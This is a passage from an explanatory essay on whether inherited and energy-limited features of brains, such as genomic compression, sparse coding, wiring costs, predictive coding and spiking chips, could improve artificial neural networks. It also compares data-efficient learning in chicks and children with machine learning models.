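The small network $g$ represents the genome. It has far fewer adjustable numbers than the large network has connections, so it can't store each connection's weight separately and must encode regularities among them. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, and used it to generate a new large network. They repeated this until the large network worked well without further training. Learned weights therefore pass to the next generation in compressed form, which doesn't happen in biology, so the algorithm models how much a small genome can hold but not how selection would find it.

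Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a more biological rule:

$$W=X_i\,O\,X_o^{T}$$

The matrices $X_i$ and $X_o$ record how active each gene is in the sending and receiving neurons, and $O$ records how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. In one version, a gene's activity depends on how far a neuron is from a central point, so a few numbers can describe any quantity of neurons. This version generated a network of more than 600,000 weights from about 150 numbers.

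| Method | Large network | Compression | Correct before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Two layers, handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Two layers, handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Nine layers, small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% |
| Barabási and colleagues | Two layers, handwritten digits | over 1,000-fold | over 90% |
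| Barabási and colleagues | Two layers, handwritten digits | about 4,000-fold | over 80% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either task. After full training, Shuvaev and colleagues' networks scored about 98% on the digits and 89% on the photographs, so the compression preserved most of the skill.

In 2019, Adam Gaier and David Ha searched for network wiring that performed well without learned weights. They gave every connection the same weight and tested each design with several values of that weight. One of these weight-agnostic networks recognised about 92% of handwritten digits with its best shared weight, and about 94% after its individual weights were trained. Wiring alone can therefore provide much of a skill, as it would have to if genes specify which neurons connect more precisely than they specify the strength of those connections.

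However, digits are an easy test. Barabási and colleagues report that a single trained layer gets 93% of them right. They also found that a non-biological method, which builds the weights from random patterns, compressed the two-layer network about as well as their own rule did, so their result is weak evidence that gene-like rules are especially good at compression. Real brains also need far more compression. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of Shuvaev's co-authors, puts the compression for the human cortex at 400,000-fold and says that technology can't yet match it.

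### A head start without faster learning

Shuvaev and colleagues were surprised to find that their compressed starting point gave networks a head start but didn't make them learn any faster. A network that began at 76% on the photographs then improved just as an ordinary network does once it has reached 76%.

A control experiment on the digits had the opposite result. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy before training fell to chance, but learning was still much faster than from an ordinary random start. Shuffling destroys the wiring pattern but keeps the mix of large and small weights, so that mix must have caused the improvement. This makes it more plausible that larger weights explain some of Midler and Vazquez's speed-up.

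Results on new tasks were mixed. A network that started with weights generated for recognising handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspected that digits were too simple for a network to learn anything general about images from them.

They then used weights generated for the photographs to start a network that had to read house numbers. A network that inherited only the first two layers learned faster than one with random weights or one with exact copies of the same two layers. A network that inherited only the last two layers did worse than one with random weights. Early layers usually respond to edges and patches of colour, which appear in almost any picture, while the last layers sort images into categories such as cats and cars.

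The compressed layers transferred better than the exact ones, which modestly supports Zador's claim that a small genome favours reusable rules. But both tasks involve small colour images, and engineers already get a similar benefit by reusing layers from trained networks. The last layers were the most specialised for the old task, so their failure to transfer is consistent with the embodied view.

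*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found similar advantages on two tasks, one requiring the network to remember an item and compare it with a later one. This shows the compression method works on more than one kind of problem. To show that an inherited starting point helps with learning in general, researchers would need to evolve or compress a starting point on one set of tasks, then test it on increasingly different ones. The control should start with the same weights in shuffled positions, so that the size of the weights can't explain the result.

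### What a newborn chick can learn from one object

Some animals can do useful things without learning. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes an experiment that blocked all neural activity in developing fish. Once the activity returned, the fish could immediately swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. They can't have needed spontaneous activity before birth, which Byrnes suggested might train some circuits. The result is evidence of innate competence, but it doesn't show that the fish learned quickly.

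To study learning from the beginning, a researcher has to control everything a newborn sees. Chicks are suitable because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care. In a 2013 study, the psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one shown from a limited range of angles. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, so Wood could test recognition by showing that object alongside an unfamiliar one and measuring which one the chick stayed near.

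The chicks recognised their object from the familiar view and from all 11 new ones, according to *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that chicks can also pick an object out from its background and keep track of a hidden one after learning from only one object, whereas machine learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images.

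Wood's group then gave artificial networks much the same visual experience. The researchers built the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what an agent would see as it moved around, and trained networks on the images without labels. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), convolutional networks solved the chicks' task. Vision transformers later solved it too, despite having weaker built-in assumptions about images. Their training method used the order of the images, treating two views close together in time as probably showing the same thing.

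The comparison favours the networks in some ways. The convolutional networks went through their images 500 times, and the researchers had to train a separate classifier to find out what each network could distinguish, whereas a chick can use what it has learned straight away. Even so, the experiment undermines the simplest argument that chicks have innate knowledge of objects. A generic learner can learn a lot about one object from a continuous stream of views, so engineers may normally use many labelled photographs as much because those photographs are poor training data as because their networks have a poor starting point.

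The virtual objects were unlike anything a chick's ancestors had seen, but birds have long had to recognise things from new angles. These experiments therefore test inherited learning on unfamiliar objects, in a kind of task the chicks' ancestors also faced.

### Children and language models

The data gap looks largest in language. A child who hears 20,000 words a day takes almost 14 years to hear 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that current language models typically train on trillions. At the child's rate, hearing one trillion would take about 137,000 years.

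The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on a child-sized amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard tracks still allow 100 million or 10 million words in the challenge's fourth year. Many of the tests check grammar, for instance whether a model gives "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks". Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first challenge, reported that its winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words.

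So models can learn basic grammar from far less text than companies give them. But a small model of this kind still lacks the knowledge and reasoning of a large one, or of a teenager. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the rules also let models go through the text ten times with no limit on computing, so a model can read a billion words in total.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a model trained on a child-sized amount of text is dominated by its inductive bias, the assumptions built into it through features such as its architecture and starting weights. An inheritance from evolution should therefore help most when data is scarce. But engineers chose the biases of the competition's winning entries. For example, the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling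 in missing words, and its method changed which words were missing as training went on.

Innate structure is one of at least four explanations for why children learn so much from so few words. Grimmer argues in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* that a fair comparison between children and language models should include the experience of a child's ancestors. An unbroken line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words, more than the roughly 300 billion word fragments used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

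The total of 730 billion words is a poor measure of what a child inherits. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years is only 4,000 generations, and parents pass on genes, not the words they heard. Natural selection also gives much coarser feedback than pretraining. Children may well inherit something that helps with language, but it can't be anything like a record of all those words.

Richer senses are another possible explanation, because a child can see the dog that people are talking about. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head, and it learned to match many words to the right objects. Sight seems less important for grammar, since blind children usually learn to speak well. In the second BabyLM Challenge, no entry that trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

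Children also choose what to look at and what to try. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in an apparatus where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other in a basket. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the ones that walked developed normal visual control of their movements. This is good evidence that active experience can teach more than passive experience, at least for an animal learning to guide its own body. There is less evidence that active experience explains how children learn grammar.

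Children learn from people who respond to them. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues exposed nine-month-old American infants to Mandarin. Playing with a live speaker helped the infants tell Mandarin sounds apart, but watching the same speakers on video did not. The way adults talk to children probably doesn't fully explain this. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which training language models on such speech didn't consistently improve their grammar in English, French or German. Imitating social learning in models has also been difficult. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither conversational text nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a model communicative.

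These explanations overlap. Infants have to find people interesting before they can learn much from them, and that interest is probably one of the reward signals they inherit. If so, the genome helps infants learn language partly by making them pay attention to speech. This would be of little use to a language model, because its training text is supplied to it.

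## Whether energy and body limits shape computations that work without them

Brains evolved under limits on energy, space and time that a machine may not share. A computation that exists only because a resource was scarce could be pointless for a machine that has plenty of that resource. For example, the fly's compass seems to need precise tuning because its ring has so few neurons, but a programmer can add more.

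But a limit can also lead to a better design, and Zador thinks the genome's small size does. In *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Danyal Akarca argues that competition pushes evolution towards efficient and often elegant solutions to hard problems such as learning and decision making. He says that modern AI models don't really reflect the trade-offs behind these solutions. A less hopeful possibility is that evolution's efficient solutions only save resources, which would help a battery-powered robot but do little for a data centre.

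### What a brain can afford

The human brain uses 20 watts, a large share of the energy available to the body. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports that the brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, and closer to 50% in infants.

Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so the same energy would run roughly 14,000 brains from birth to age 20. This comparison favors the brain because it leaves out the energy earlier generations used while evolution shaped it. It also leaves out that a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes.

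Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out how much activity the brain's energy supply allows. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, powered by a fuel molecule called ATP. Lennie estimated that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. About half of them power the spike's effects on the receiving neurons, and a third power its travel along the neuron's output fibre.

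Most of the cortex's energy goes on keeping cells alive and ready to fire. Lennie calculated that about $3.9\times10^{20}$ ATP molecules a minute remain for pumping back the ions that spikes let through, which takes $2.2\times10^9$ molecules per spike. Shared among 19 billion neurons, this allows an average of

$$\frac{3.9\times10^{20}/60}{2.2\times10^{9}\times1.9\times10^{10}}\approx0.16\ \text{spikes per second}$$

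Lennie treated 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. The cortex therefore has enough energy for only about one neuron in 312 to signal strongly at any moment, even if all the others are silent.

That figure is probably too low. When Lennie chose extreme values that all lowered the energy used per spike, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second, or about one strongly active neuron in 53. *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012) says that the early budgets needed revising because spikes in mammals use energy more efficiently than assumed. Even at 0.94 spikes per second, most of the cortex has to be quiet most of the time.

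The brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental effort, so an active region must draw on a fixed supply. Lennie suggests that selective attention therefore has a physiological purpose, because the brain has only enough energy to use a small part of its machinery at once. A machine with a larger power supply might not need to be so selective.

### Why expensive signals favour sparse activity

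In a *sparse code*, only a small fraction of neurons are active at a time. William Levy and Robert Baxter showed in 1996 how the best fraction depends on the price of a signal. Suppose a silent neuron costs 1 unit of energy, an active one costs $r$ units, and a fraction $p$ of neurons are active. The information per unit of energy is at most

$$\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{(1-p)+r\,p}$$

The top line is the number of bits that each neuron can carry, and the bottom line is its average cost. The ratio is highest when

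$$p=(1-p)^r$$

By Lennie's figures, a strong signal uses more than 100 times as much energy as keeping a neuron at rest for the same time. With $r=100$, the best $p$ is about 0.033, so about one neuron in 30 should be active. This code carries about 2.5 times as much information per unit of energy as one in which half the neurons are active.

If silence and activity use the same amount of energy, however, $r$ is 1 and the best $p$ is one half. A graphics processor doing ordinary dense calculations is close to this case, because multiplying by zero usually takes about as much work as multiplying by any other number. An engineer could reuse Levy and Baxter's formula for such a machine but would get a different $p$ from the brain's, because $r$ is different.

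Sparse codes also have advantages that don't depend on energy. Zador and colleagues say they are more robust to noise. In the fly's learning centre, they keep similar smells apart. Keeping similar inputs apart would be useful on any hardware, but the level of activity that is best for learning may not be the one that saves the most energy.

Engineers have also used a kind of sparsity to save computing. DeepSeek's V3 language model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word fragment, which it sends to a few specialised parts of the network. Its designers didn't need to copy the cortex to arrive at this approach, because they also had reason to limit the resources used at each step.

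### Moving information costs more than processing it

Sending information takes a lot of energy in both brains and computers. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The ratio depends on which of a neuron's activities count as computing. They also calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times the minimum energy that physics allows, so evolution has not brought the brain close to that limit.

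*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that a modern chip uses about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers but can use about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much energy.

The number of connections in a dense network also grows much faster than the number of units. If each of $n$ units connects to every other, there are about $n^2$ connections, so a million units need about a trillion. If each unit has only 1,000 connections, a million units need a billion, and doubling the number of units only doubles the number of connections. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difference in energy use, which grows with the square of the number of neurons in dense chips but in proportion to the number of neurons in biological systems.

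Computers therefore share at least one of the brain's limits, so the brain's ways of avoiding long-distance communication are better candidates for copying than its exact level of activity. Copying them could make a machine cheaper to run, but wouldn't necessarily make it better at solving unfamiliar problems.

### Networks that pay for long connections

Jascha Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues tested what happens when a network has to pay for its wiring, in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023). They gave every unit a position in three-dimensional space and trained the network to minimise a total of this kind:

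$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|\,d_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the network's error on its task, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The term $c_{ij}$ measures how easily signals can pass between the two units by direct and indirect routes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly wiring is penalized. Other things equal, a connection four times as long is penalized four times as much. A long connection is penalized especially heavily if signals can already travel easily between its two ends.

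In the task, the networks had to remember a goal and then choose which way to move to reach it. During training, they developed modules, which are groups of units with many connections inside the group and few outside it. They also became "small-world" networks, in which most connections are local but a signal can reach any unit in a few steps. Units with similar functions were near each other, and individual units responded to mixtures of different kinds of information. All these features are common in the primate cortex.

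This is a good explanation of why several features of the cortex occur together. It also suggests that an engineer who wants these features doesn't need a connectome, because adding one term to the training objective can produce them.

The effect on performance is less impressive. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks still performed their tasks well, so the wiring cost did little harm. It also cites related sparse networks that learned faster and from less data than fully connected ones. But a fully connected network is a weak baseline, and the advantage could come from having fewer connections rather than shorter ones.

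Shakiba and colleagues placed their network's units at the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex instead of on an artificial grid. In some versions, they also based the starting weights on correlations in those neurons' activity. They compared 11 versions on three short decision tasks, training each version 20 times. Real positions generally worked better than the grid, and one version with both kinds of mouse data averaged 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1% on the three tasks.

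The largest improvement came from the starting weights, not from a limit on wiring. The networks did about as well when the researchers broke the match between each neuron's position and its starting weights. They did worse when the researchers drew new weights at random from the same overall distribution, so the original weights apparently had some useful arrangement.

Several of the comparison networks stayed near chance on two of the tasks. Recurrent networks can normally learn simple decisions like these, so those networks may have had poor settings, and the mouse data may mainly have made training easier. Another result is consistent with this. When Shakiba and colleagues allowed only positive connections, every network with random starting weights fell to near chance, while those that started with mouse-based weights still did well.

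*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* also found that the brain's geometry improved networks' learning more than sending the task's inputs and outputs through the appropriate brain systems did. The geometry shaped the networks' organisation early in training, but they partly lost that organisation as they learned the task. A limit on distance may therefore be most useful as a starting bias that an engineer could relax later.

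### Saving energy by predicting

*Predictive coding* is a theory in which the brain predicts its own sensory input and mostly passes on the part it failed to predict. Abdullahi Ali and colleagues tested whether this could arise just from saving energy, in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (2022). They penalised the total input to each unit, before the unit converts it into an output. We can write the penalty as

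$$E=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|s_i(t)+\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j(t-1)\Big|$$

Here $s_i$ is the signal that unit $i$ receives from the senses, $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$. $N$ is the number of units and $T$ is the number of time steps.

Inhibition saves energy only when the prediction is good. Suppose the senses send a unit a signal of 0.8. If the other units have predicted this and send −0.7, the total is 0.1 and energy use falls by seven-eighths. If the expected signal doesn't arrive, the total is −0.7 and the network has wasted energy.

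The trained networks learned to predict and inhibit their input. Penalising total input reduced the estimated energy use more than penalising the units' output did. The results changed little when the assumed energy used by spikes ranged from zero to ten times the original estimate.

Language models show that prediction is useful for much more than saving energy, so here scarcity led to a computation with wide uses. But engineers trained language models to predict directly and didn't need an energy penalty. The energy savings also don't show that the networks became better at any other task. It is still uncertain how much the brain relies on predictive coding, since Zador and colleagues describe the direct evidence for it as contested.

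Synapses that sometimes fail to transmit may be a better example of an energy saving that has wider benefits. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021) describes a model network that learns how reliable each synapse should be while it learns to recognise objects in images. The paper measures energy use by the expected strength of each synapse, so a synapse that often fails counts as using less energy.

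The network can save energy by keeping only its most important synapses reliable. Their reliability then marks them as the ones to protect when the network learns something new, which reduces forgetting. A machine with unlimited electricity would still face forgetting, one of the main obstacles to the continual learning that Sutton wants.

Engineers already have other ways to find important connections. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters to an old task and makes the important ones harder to change. Unreliable synapses would be worth copying only if they worked better than methods like this one, not just better than ordinary training.

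### Walking without a controller

A machine's body can produce much of its movement, as the dead trout's did. In 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a controller. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and gravity replaces the energy lost when a foot hits the ground.

Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight and distance. A machine of mass $m$ that walks a distance $d$ down a slope of angle $\theta$ loses $mgd\sin\theta$ of gravitational energy, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Its cost of transport is therefore

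$$\frac{mgd\sin\theta}{mgd}=\sin\theta$$

On a slope of 3 degrees, this is about 0.05.

Walking on level ground requires another source of energy. In 2005, Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues described robots that added small motors to this kind of body. One, built at Cornell University, had a cost of transport of about 0.2, roughly the same as a person's. The researchers estimated 3.2 for Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot that controlled its joints much more precisely. The Cornell robot's only sensors detected when its feet touched the ground, and its controller only switched motors on or off once per step.

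A controller still has to replace lost energy, and a more useful robot would also need to steer, stop and recover from a push. The robot's methods for timing a push-off would be little use without legs. It might choose a destination using methods that are useful elsewhere, but its pendulum-like legs don't make that choice easier. Passive walking therefore supports the embodied view in the same way the trout does.

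Zador and colleagues give similar examples from animals. Tendons store and release energy as an animal moves, and the retina detects edges and motion before anything reaches the brain, which greatly reduces the information it has to send. Stronger motors and more training can partly make up for a robot's stiff limbs. Zador and colleagues also note that legged robots with learned controllers can now walk on natural terrain, though they still have to carry their own power supply.

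### Chips modelled on the brain

*Neuromorphic* chips copy some features of nervous systems in hardware. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, has artificial neurons that communicate with spikes and compute only when a spike arrives. Inactive neurons therefore use little energy, as in the cortex, and the chip can save a lot of energy when few are active. Zador and colleagues say that wider use depends on algorithms designed for such chips from the start, because trimming dense networks afterwards isn't enough.

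In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters for the Loihi 2 chip. Their early results suggested that it could produce text up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics processor, with half the energy. The comparison changed both the chip and the model's design, so the improvement can't be attributed to the chip alone. They also reported that simplifying the model's numbers to suit the chip didn't reduce its accuracy. This simplification makes the model more efficient but doesn't improve its abilities.

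A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried a larger version of the idea the same year with SpikingBrain. The team made the smaller of its two models, which has 7 billion parameters, by converting an existing transformer and training it further. About 69% of the model's possible spikes were absent, and it handled very long texts much faster than an ordinary transformer. It kept most of the original model's performance on standard tests. The team ran it on graphics processors, so any energy savings from neuromorphic hardware were only estimates.

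Both results fit the view that the brain's economical features mainly save resources. But they aren't a fair test of what such systems could eventually do, because nearly all AI investment goes into transformers on dense chips. Chirimuuta also applies her objection about missing chemical signals to neuromorphic chips, because they copy only the brain's spikes.

Saving energy could still make AI more capable indirectly. If a company has a fixed supply of electricity and halves the energy each training step uses, it can run twice as many steps. The resulting model might be better at many things, but the improvement would come from the extra training, and any other way of saving the same energy would work equally well.

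An experiment could separate this indirect benefit from a direct one. Researchers could train a sparse, spiking network and an ordinary network on the same data, then test both on unfamiliar tasks. They would run the training and tests twice, once under a strict energy limit and once with as much energy as either network could use. If the spiking network did better only under the limit, its advantage would come from using less energy. If it also did better when energy was plentiful, the brain's shortage of energy would have produced something useful even to machines without that shortage.
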